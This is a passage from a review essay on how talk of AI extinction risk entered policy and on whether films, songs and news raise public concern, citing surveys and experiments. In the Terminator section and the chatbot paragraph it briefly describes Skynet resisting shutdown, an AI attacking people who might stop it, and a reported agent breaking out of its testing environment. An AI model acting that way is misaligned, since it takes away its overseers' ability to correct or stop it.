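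The third group matters most for judging the media's influence, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give no separate result for it. They say that even news articles that reject talk of extinction present humanity as threatened, but the article they quote in support is a commentary from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the study about how CNN or *The New York Times* presented AI, let alone whether their coverage affected officials.

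A corpus like this can show that a way of speaking exists and what tends to accompany it, but not how common it is, because the researchers looked for official documents that discussed AI in connection with security or risk and would have missed the many that did not. Long reports also contribute far more codings than a one-sentence statement. Some counts reflect a document's subject more than the speaker's attitude. For example, "militarisation" made up 43.7% of the codings in a Congressional Research Service report, but the report was about AI and national security. Most importantly, all 25 texts come from speakers, so counting their words can't establish whether the audience accepted what they said.

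### Humanity or the nation

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay, "Situational Awareness". He argued that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, that the American government would end up running a project to build it, and that the free world had to get there before China. He took the danger of losing control seriously, but he thought researchers could probably solve that problem if America raced ahead and gained a lead of a year or two, which would give them time to be careful.

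In his 2023 doctoral thesis, Sears supported his argument about great-power rivalry with cases since 1945, including nuclear and biological weapons. Critics who draw on that argument say Aschenbrenner's essay helps to bring about the race it forecasts, since each side will hurry if it expects the other to. They also say he dismisses a pause too quickly and underestimates how a nuclear-armed rival might react if it expected to fall permanently behind.

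His defenders reply that cooperation may not be possible, and that a government that declines to race because it hopes for a treaty could end up with neither the treaty nor the lead. Sears's cases don't settle whether they are right, because states may fall back on national security when they have no prospect of agreement. The critics have a stronger objection to the word "inevitable", because the American and Soviet governments did agree to limit some weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

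Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that national security measures sometimes protect everyone. If the United States made its companies guard their models against Chinese spies, it would also keep those models from terrorists. If it made them remove a model's ability to help with biological weapons, people in other countries would be safer too. The conflict is sharpest over speed, because a government can't both slow down for humanity's sake and hurry to beat a rival. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match people across most tasks. This would have been an exceptional measure, but it would have accelerated the technology that the signatories of the open letters had called a danger.

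The Chinese government has its own idea of what AI safety means. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from China, the European Union and the United States between 2023 and 2025. It measures how often words appear within 15 words of each other, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always together.

In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", was most closely associated with "stability" (0.242). "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" (0.517) in the European texts and with "robustness" (0.383) in the American ones. The most influential terms in the Chinese network concerned generated content and its labelling. Chinese officials who promise "AI safety" may be thinking of chatbots that spread forbidden material, while American officials may be thinking of software that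 fails unpredictably.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate fundamentally different things under the same name. This seems too strong, since some of the differences must come from comparing different kinds of document. The EU's AI Act is a product-safety law, so it has to discuss conformity assessments. Guo and Zhang also assume that the major powers have securitised AI, yet none of the leading terms in their results refers to extinction or loss of control. The results look more like evidence that officials in all three places turned a frightening idea into routine administration, if they took it up at all.

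By 2025 Western governments were also giving more weight to national interests in AI policy. At the Paris AI summit in February, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

### Did companies spread the idea because it helped them?

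Some critics explain politicians' new talk of extinction differently. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies promoted a distant danger to divert attention from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, which governments were about to regulate. Evidence that this talk helped the companies would not by itself show that they spread it for that reason.

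There is some evidence that warning of catastrophe helped AI companies. Executives who said their products might be catastrophic gained meetings with heads of government and seats at the Bletchley summit. While OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation in public, his company lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, ten "catastrophist" and 13 enthusiastic. It argues that writers on both sides tend to treat AI as an agent with a future of its own, which hides the people who build it and makes democratic control seem less possible. If this is right, a company could benefit from such language whatever its motives.

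But talk of existential risk also led to efforts to regulate AI companies. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In Europe, legislators added duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so the companies faced more rules under the AI Act than under the original proposal. Some in the industry never wanted such talk. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos, including one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who regards regulation as an enemy of progress and dismisses cautious views as Frankenstein and Terminator stories.

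Kayser-Bril bases his case about motives largely on timing and behaviour, pointing out that Musk and other executives signed the pause letter and then didn't pause. This makes Musk look insincere, particularly since he launched a rival AI company that year. But the signatories had asked for everyone to pause, and a laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors without making them safer.

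He also says, not quite accurately, that official documents before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the possibility of superintelligent machines driving humans to extinction. It described this as a familiar subject of science fiction and concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy. Officials knew of the idea seven years before the letters but did not act on it.

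Kayser-Bril notes that von der Leyen praised the industry's "voluntary rules" moments after quoting the warning. In between, however, she urged the parliament to adopt a binding law as soon as possible.

The strongest reply is that many of these people held the view before they had anything to gain from it. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio is an academic. Bareis and colleagues, who are critical of the whole debate, acknowledge that such scientists give it considerable legitimacy.

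Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the tobacco executives who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to sow doubt about cancer. Historians can describe that strategy in detail because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their files. No similar files have emerged from an AI company, and Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed talk of extinction worked and used it than that they secretly agreed on it. That is plausible for some of them, and people can sincerely hold a belief that is also useful to them. On the evidence so far, such talk gave AI companies access and some influence over the agenda, but the claim that they spread it for this purpose is mostly conjecture.

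### Exceptional measures and ordinary ones

If governments had accepted AI as a threat to humanity's survival, one would expect them to have broken some of their normal rules in response. Campaigners gave them many chances to do so. After the pause letter, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged the countries attending the Seoul summit in May 2024 to ban AI agents capable of long-term planning until someone proved them safe. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, and CyberScoop counted more than 700 signatories, including Nobel laureates, artists, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. By mid-2026 no government had adopted any of these proposals.

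Governments mostly adopted ordinary measures. Biden's order made developers of very large models report on their training and test results, as regulators already require of drug companies and aircraft makers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells contrast this with a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every model above some level of capability, which they think would need securitisation first. Biden did base the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents unusual power over industry, but he used that power only to require reports. The AI Act works through classification, documentation and fines. The testing institutes in Britain and America depended on companies' cooperation.

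A few measures look more drastic, but governments justified them on other grounds. Italy's data protection authority was enforcing privacy law when it blocked ChatGPT, although the block came about a week after the pause letter and could look like a response to it. The authority lifted the block within a month, once OpenAI had made changes. The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China disrupt normal trade considerably, but they began in October 2022, before either letter, and their purpose was to protect American military superiority.

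The power to suspend a dangerous model, proposed in Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, came closest to an exceptional measure. The act was still only a bill, and the power has precedents, since regulators can ground an aircraft or recall a drug.

The 1998 version of the theory is easier to meet, since it only requires that a government could have justified emergency measures. Whether one could have is harder to judge, but SB 1047 is a reasonable test. The bill would have imposed testing and liability requirements, which are normal in other dangerous industries. California's legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models escaped regulation. If supporters could not get ordinary precautions past a governor in 2024, they would have had little chance of getting a moratorium.

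## Do films, series and songs change what audiences think?

Dowden was probably right to expect his audience at the United Nations to associate warnings about AI with science fiction, but knowing a story well doesn't necessarily make people fear what it depicts. The indirect route from culture to policy starts only if a film, series or song makes people more worried than they would otherwise have been. Researchers have tested this mostly on subjects other than AI existential risk. The closest tests concern "killer robots", the campaigners' name for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

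### Killer robots

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on American policy for autonomous weapons, has asked whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had not made the Terminator films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the question from his book. In Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter describes commentators who blamed Hollywood for an unfounded fear of killer machines. One of them, Joshua Foust, traced the concern partly to American science fiction.

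If films turn people against autonomous weapons, a name that recalls those films should make people more hostile to the weapons. Carpenter tested this in a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the result in Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations. She asked them about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half read dry terms such as "autonomous weapons", and the other half read about "lethal robots" or "killer robots". The difference between the two groups' answers was within the survey's margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons whatever she called them, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly.

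Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a statistically significant effect on the sample as a whole. (The two analyses of the phrase probably draw on the same survey, in which case they count as one result.)

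These results rule out a large effect but not a small one. With 500 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 6 percentage points to be reliably distinguishable from chance. Reading a list of titles is also very slight exposure to fiction. By 2018 nearly every American adult had grown up with the Terminator films or references to them, so the experiment had no group that fiction had never reached. The results suggest that one more reminder adds little to people's opposition, but they don't show how much of that opposition decades of films had already produced.

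Young and Carpenter did find an effect among people who had watched a lot of science fiction. These people opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if they had answered the film questions first. Their greater opposition is only a correlation, since fans may differ from everyone else in age, politics or interest in technology. Their stronger response after the film questions is better evidence because Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions, though anyone who divides a sample into enough groups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance.

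When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, and Young and Carpenter conclude that people oppose the weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves. This is decent evidence that the opposition did not come from the name campaigners gave the weapons. It is weaker evidence that films had no effect, because people often don't know where they picked up an intuition. Someone who learned from a film to distrust armed machines could sincerely give a moral reason for opposing them.

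Campaigners were ambivalent about the films. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates of a ban and observed their main events. The advocates often found the association with fiction a burden, even though they had named their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Her conversations with them suggested that the name was meant mostly for journalists, and she thought it had worked. The name may do harm with diplomats, though, and it made the campaign easy for opponents to criticize. The Forbes writer Gregory McNeal, for example, accused the campaign of scare tactics.

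### What viewers of science fiction think about technology

If anything, surveys link watching science fiction to more support for technology in general, not less. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* (2025), Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist yet: copying a human mind into a computer and making another planet habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading. On a five-point scale, each step up in how often they watched went with about a quarter of a point more support. Viewers who felt more immersed in what they watched were more supportive of remaking planets and more likely to believe that people would develop both technologies.

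Earlier surveys point in a similar direction for AI. In 2022 Brewer and other colleagues found that Americans who watched more science fiction tended to support AI more. Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues found in *Fictional scenarios, real concerns* that people who paid more attention to science fiction saw both more risk and more benefit in human genome editing. Liberals and conservatives who paid a lot of attention to science fiction also differed less in how concerned they were.

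All of these are correlations. People who already like gadgets may choose to watch films about them, and no survey of habits can fully correct for that. Still, if films about machines turning on their makers generally frightened people a lot, we would expect to see it in these results, and we don't. Perhaps frightening films also make a technology look exciting, or perhaps viewers judge technologies by their use, and dislike an armed robot but welcome one that does the housework.

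In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 young adults to watch one of two feature films from 2012, which avoided the problem of viewers choosing their own films. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends his service robot. The comparison film follows three journalists who interview a man with a time machine. People who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what a humanoid robot is. Those with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later.

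Only the film was randomly assigned, so the later steps in that sequence are again correlations. The sample was also small, at 56 people. The robot in the film was likeable. A film about a murderous robot might have clarified the idea just as well but made viewers less willing to have a robot at home.

In the most recent study, *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) examined what people can imagine rather than what they support. They interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, 30 before the release of ChatGPT and 30 well after it. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

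The students interviewed could easily imagine bad futures with AI. For many, the first image was from *The Terminator*, and about a third of the sample used a film as shorthand, such as "Like the Matrix!", and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, such as better hospitals and schools. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap", and they worry that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it hard to argue for one.

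The students mostly did not expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the problems might. This fits the idea that fiction supplies vocabulary and offers some support for a weak effect on concern. But there was no comparison group of students who had grown up without Hollywood films, and disasters may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever people have watched.

### How large the effects are, and how long they last

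Experiments on other subjects give a better idea of how a single work can affect its audience. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested dystopian fiction, which usually shows a few heroes resisting a cruel government. In their first experiment, which they describe in Good Authority, some participants read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, others did the same with *Divergent*, and a control group saw neither.

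According to Alliance for Peacebuilding's *How does fiction shape politics and what can we learn from analyzing its impact on public attitudes?*, all participants then rated how justified five actions are against an unjust government, from civil disobedience to armed rebellion, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always"). The groups that had seen dystopian fiction were about 8 points more willing to justify radical action.

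Violence alone might have caused this effect, so in the second experiment Jones and Paris added clips from the *Fast & Furious* films, which are violent but show no rebellion. In the third they added news footage of real protests in Thailand. Neither had the effect of *The Hunger Games*. The news result is surprising, since one might expect real protests to be more persuasive than fictional ones. Perhaps viewers of the fiction knew who was in the right, but viewers of the news knew too little about Thai politics to tell.

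Jones and Paris also expected dystopian stories to reduce people's trust in government and their sense that they could influence it, but found no evidence of either effect. A work can therefore change an opinion its critics hadn't considered without changing the one they worried about. For example, a film about a rogue AI might make people angrier at technology companies without making them think extinction is more likely.

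An effect of 8 points is fairly typical. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments on persuasive stories and found average correlations of about 0.17 with beliefs and 0.19 with attitudes. These effects are real but small. A correlation of 0.17 means the story accounts for about 3% of the variation in what people believe afterwards.

Most of those experiments took place in laboratories, where participants cannot switch to something else. Anthony Leiserowitz instead surveyed 529 American adults some weeks after the cinema release of *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which a sudden shift in the climate freezes New York within days. He found that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers remained more concerned than non-viewers after he adjusted for differences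 in politics and background, but people already uneasy about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film.

The film was one of the biggest releases of its year, and about a tenth of American adults had seen it in cinemas. If it caused the entire 11-point difference, it raised national concern by about 1 point. Leiserowitz found no visible shift in public opinion as a whole.

In a British study of the same film, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers before and after they saw it. The film made people more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe it would cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble separating the science from the spectacle, and some seem to have discounted both. Many said they wanted to do something about climate change but did not know what.

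*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore's documentary about climate change, included a list of things viewers could do. Jessica Nolan surveyed people at cinemas and then ran a second study with students. Those who had seen the film knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned about it, and were more willing to cut their own emissions. When Nolan followed up with the students a month later, they had not reliably acted on that willingness.

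Grant Jacobsen measured behaviour directly, using records of who bought carbon offsets, which are payments to cancel out one's own emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases within ten miles of a cinema that showed it rose by 50% relative to other areas. The two kinds of area had similar buying patterns at other times, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to cinemas showing the film where environmentalists lived. But there was little sign that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

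A 50% rise is impressive, but it represents few extra buyers because few people bought offsets in the first place. The lack of repeat purchases matters more for policy. Legislation usually takes years, so a burst of concern that fades within a year has to come when politicians can use it.

Some effects of fiction last, and a few grow over time. In a 2007 experiment, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave people a story that contained false claims. Two weeks later, the readers believed the claims more than they had immediately after reading, probably because they remembered the claims but forgot that they came from a story. Beliefs that take no effort to hold may therefore persist or strengthen, while habits that take money and effort fade. If so, a film might have a more lasting effect on whether people tell pollsters they are worried about AI than on whether they write to a legislator or change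 their vote.

### Why a story might change a belief

Psychologists' most common explanation for how stories change beliefs is absorption, which they call transportation. People absorbed in a story argue with it less because they are following what happens. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave students a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping centre. The students who felt most absorbed were the most likely to agree afterwards that psychiatric patients need more supervision. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference. Absorption may not fully explain the result, because readers who already feared psychiatric patients could have found the story more gripping.

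Drezner's explanation, ease of recall, is simpler, and the example that comes to mind doesn't have to be real. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues later found that imagining an event can have the opposite effect when the event is hard to picture. Students asked to imagine catching a disease with vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. An AI catastrophe without robots, in which software gradually takes control of money and infrastructure, is also hard to picture.

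The political scientists Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave go further, arguing that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences", impressions of events they never lived through, which they later use much like memories. A voter who has never been near a submarine may have a firm sense of how crews behave under pressure without recalling that it came from a thriller. If Daniel and Musgrave are right, fiction should matter most where people have the least experience of their own, and AI existential risk looks like an ideal case because nobody has experienced losing control of a superintelligence.

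In a supporting study published in 2003, Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues found that readers use false information from short stories to answer general-knowledge questions. But the stories in such studies usually have ordinary settings. Appel and colleagues note that when David Rapp and others put the same kind of information into fantasy stories, readers still used it, but less often. People seem to keep what they learn from unrealistic fiction somewhat separate from what they believe about the world. That would also explain why the Budapest students could describe a war against the machines in detail without expecting one.

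Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, and Vicsek and Pinter suggest that this experience may change how much people rely on films when they imagine the future. It's unclear whether that would make them more or less concerned. A chatbot that helps with homework makes Skynet seem remote, but news of an agent that broke out of its testing environment makes it seem less so.

### The dispute over *The Terminator*

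People who want the public to take AI risk seriously disagree about whether *The Terminator* helps them, and many prominent ones have kept their distance from it. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in a 2021 podcast that crazy science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of robots with guns and a deep loathing for humanity will find the idea ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of extinction from AI, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

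The best defence of the comparison comes from skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who quotes both of them. He begins with the plot, in which Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film it decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. An AI that attacks people because they might stop it is almost exactly what Yudkowsky and others have warned about. Piper's complaint would suit *The Matrix* better, since a machine in that film compares humanity to a disease.

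skluug then argues that denying the resemblance is bad strategy as well as inaccurate. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* has already understood two of the main ideas, that machines may become more powerful than people and that they may not share our goals. An expert who replies "no" and then describes machines killing everyone will leave that person confused, or suspicious. And since the idea of extinction sounds crazy in any case, skluug thinks it better to admit this with good humour than to pretend to be saying something else.

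The best case against the comparison rests on how audiences respond to the films, not on Skynet's motives. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public knows only of Terminator-style dangers and dismisses them as silly. On this view, people treat the whole subject as entertainment. The films may also mislead viewers about how the danger would unfold. Humans notice it, organise an army and hold out for decades against machines that fight with guns and are not particularly clever, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that we would have time to react. skluug concedes that the war is too fair a fight, but says there would be no film if humans had no chance. He concludes that real AI risk is "worse than Terminator", which is true enough but somewhat weakens the claim that the film is a good introduction to it.

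The LessWrong post still proposes a realistic blockbuster, which would open in mid-2025 with unreliable chatbots and build so slowly that the world ends only in the last few minutes. Its precedents include *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, and the two climate films. The post says that *The Day After Tomorrow* significantly changed voting patterns, but this overstates the evidence, because Leiserowitz found no shift in the population as a whole and measured only what people said they intended to do. The post also credits *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about swarms of armed drones, with prompting policy debates on autonomous weapons, but governments had already been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

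skluug has a precedent too, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both released in 1998, made a splash at about the time when the American search for dangerous asteroids won lasting support. But in 1994, soon after fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, a committee of the House of Representatives had already asked NASA to plan such a search. Ord himself mentions the comet first, and doubts that the success would carry over to other risks.

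The evidence on audiences gives some support to each side. Carpenter said she tested the phrase "killer robots" partly to see whether it would make the weapons seem silly. It did not, and it did not frighten people either. That counts against the fear of ridicule, at least from the general public and about a danger that is easier to believe in than extinction. As skluug would hope, the Budapest students used the films to get quickly to the idea of machines out of control, and many then considered what a milder, more believable version would look like.

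On the other hand, Rapp's fantasy stories and the British study of *The Day After Tomorrow* both suggest that people discount a danger presented in an outlandish form. The officials and campaigners who had to argue the case also found the association with fiction unhelpful. Dowden and many of Carpenter's interviewees had to address it before they could make their point.

skluug seems right about the plot, and right that flat denial is a poor answer to a reasonable question. His opponents are probably right that the comparison costs something with officials, who risk looking foolish in front of colleagues in a way that a cinema audience does not. Neither side has shown that the film changes how likely people think a catastrophe is. A direct test would be cheap: give two groups the same short explanation of how people could lose control of an AI, mention *The Terminator* in only one version,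 and ask both how well they understood the danger and how likely they think it is.

### Songs

Songs might work differently from films because they are shorter and people hear them far more often. *We Are F#*king F#*ked!* (2026), an essay named after a song by the rock band Muse, discusses ten songs about global catastrophe, from Bob Dylan's "A Hard Rain's A-Gonna Fall" (1962) onwards. Its most specific claim about politics is that in 1983 radio brought Nena's "99 Luftballons" to nearly everyone in West Germany at once. The essay argues that this created a shared emotional experience that politicians could not ignore, and that Soviet openness and nuclear disarmament followed.

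The first part is plausible. The song reached number one in West Germany that spring and was hard to avoid. But the essay cites no poll, speech or memoir to show that any politician felt pressure from it, and West German politics in 1983 suggests that politicians could ignore such pressure. The dispute was over new American nuclear missiles, which NATO had decided in 1979 to station in Western Europe. Helmut Kohl, who supported the missiles, won the election in March 1983. In October hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against them. The Bundestag approved them anyway in November, and the first ones arrived within days.

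The peace movement was also older than the song. Some 300,000 people had protested in Bonn in October 1981. Fear of nuclear war could explain both the demonstrations and the record sales, which confounds any claim that the song moved politics. The song may have reached people who would never have gone to a rally, such as teenagers, and some of them may later have voted for the Greens, who first entered the Bundestag in March 1983. Showing this would require surveys that asked about both the song and the missiles. The treaty that removed the missiles came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow, and linking it to the song would require a long chain of argument.

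The essay's second claim is that music has since lost this power because streaming services and social media choose songs to suit each listener, so a protest song now reaches mostly people who already agree with it. The essay cites no study for this either. There is some evidence that personalization narrows what people hear. In 2020, researchers from Spotify and the University of Toronto reported that users listened to a narrower range of music when they relied on the service's recommendations. But the study measured musical variety, not the range of political messages, and people with opposite politics can have the same pop star in their feeds. The radio audience was also already divided in 1983, since stations and listeners had long split by age and taste.

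The best-measured effect of any recent song also comes from the streaming era. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", named after the number of a suicide prevention line. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2021 that the line received almost 10,000 more calls than expected, an increase of about 7%, over the 34 days when the song drew the most attention. They also estimated 245 fewer suicides than expected in that period. Two of the three peaks in attention followed performances at televised award shows, so the essay may be right about broadcasting. The song also gave listeners a specific action to take, which songs about the end of the world almost never do.

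The evidence on political opinions, as opposed to actions such as calling a helpline, comes mainly from the laboratory. Tobias Greitemeyer and Anne Schwab reported in 2014 that people who had just heard songs in favour of integration expressed less prejudice than people who had heard neutral songs. They measured this shortly afterwards, so the study provides little evidence about what listeners think a month later.

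None of these measured effects concerns AI. The essay discusses songs about AI, such as Muse's "Algorithm" (2018), in which software quietly makes humanity obsolete, but it interprets their lyrics and does not study their listeners. It also takes the success of "In the Year 2525", a number one hit in 1969 in which machines take over the work of the human body, as a sign that audiences were receptive to the theme, though the chart position shows only that people bought the record. The essay concludes that popular music is a barometer of the public's mood, often registering it before it appears in policy or public debate. If so, a wave of gloomy songs about AI would be evidence that people were already worried, but it would not explain why.

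## Do news coverage and public warnings raise concern about AI?

People generally expect news to be true, so a warning about extinction on a news site should be more likely to change their beliefs than the same warning in a film. The effect of news coverage on public concern depends first on how often journalists report such warnings.

### How often the news mentions extinction

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Software labelled the situations described in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. For example, it labelled a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images as "Warning",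 with the artists as the speaker.

The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. The "Warning" label became about three times as common relative to the others, and the share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people read 400 sentences that had such labels, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud. The share about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28% by one reader's count and 30.5% by the other's.

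Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused these changes. Their second period ended on 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter and the first day of coverage of the extinction statement. Some of the extra warnings therefore probably appeared because people campaigned to get them into the news. A vague threat is also not necessarily a threat of extinction.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured more directly the share of coverage that mentions extinction. They gathered English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI, summarise the effects and sort them into categories. The "existential" category covered extinction, loss of control and AI that works against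 human interests.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

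An article could count in several rows. When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices with their own on 1,060 summaries, they found that it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. The true share for extinction and loss of control might be 5% or 10%, but it is very unlikely to be close to the share for jobs and misinformation.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa.

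*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second analysis, examined 12,385 articles from six countries. Its list of risks differs from the first analysis's and puts extinction in the same category as ordinary software failures. A fifth of the American articles mentioned something in this category. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Allaham and colleagues base this contrast on examples rather than a count, and right-leaning outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles. Both analyses drew on the same news database for the same period, so neither independently confirms the other.

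All three studies left out articles behind paywalls, so they are a better guide to what the general public can read for free than to what a minister's staff reads. They also end before the incidents and warnings of 2026. A count gives a sentence near the end of an article the same weight as a front-page headline, although readers are far more likely to remember the headline.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

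In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of such headlines in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

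Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how significant each would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows how far people who had read about catastrophe differed from the control group, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and a dash means the experiment did not use that scale.

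| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
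| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Warnings about extinction change what people think, but only slightly. Reading five headlines shifted readers' answers by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Someone who follows the news will see many more than five in a year. Hoes and Gilardi did not follow people over time, though, so their experiments can't show whether the effects add up or wear off.

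The "capability" question also has a problem. It asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a harm, and after the first experiment Hoes and Gilardi suspected that people's answers mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. Someone could easily come to think that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting it to cause one.

Participants considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm, and immediate harms remained their main worry even when they had just read about extinction. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. The rating scale stopped at ten, which may not have left enough room to show the difference. Or people may find extinction so hard to picture that they don't consider how bad it would be.

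### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

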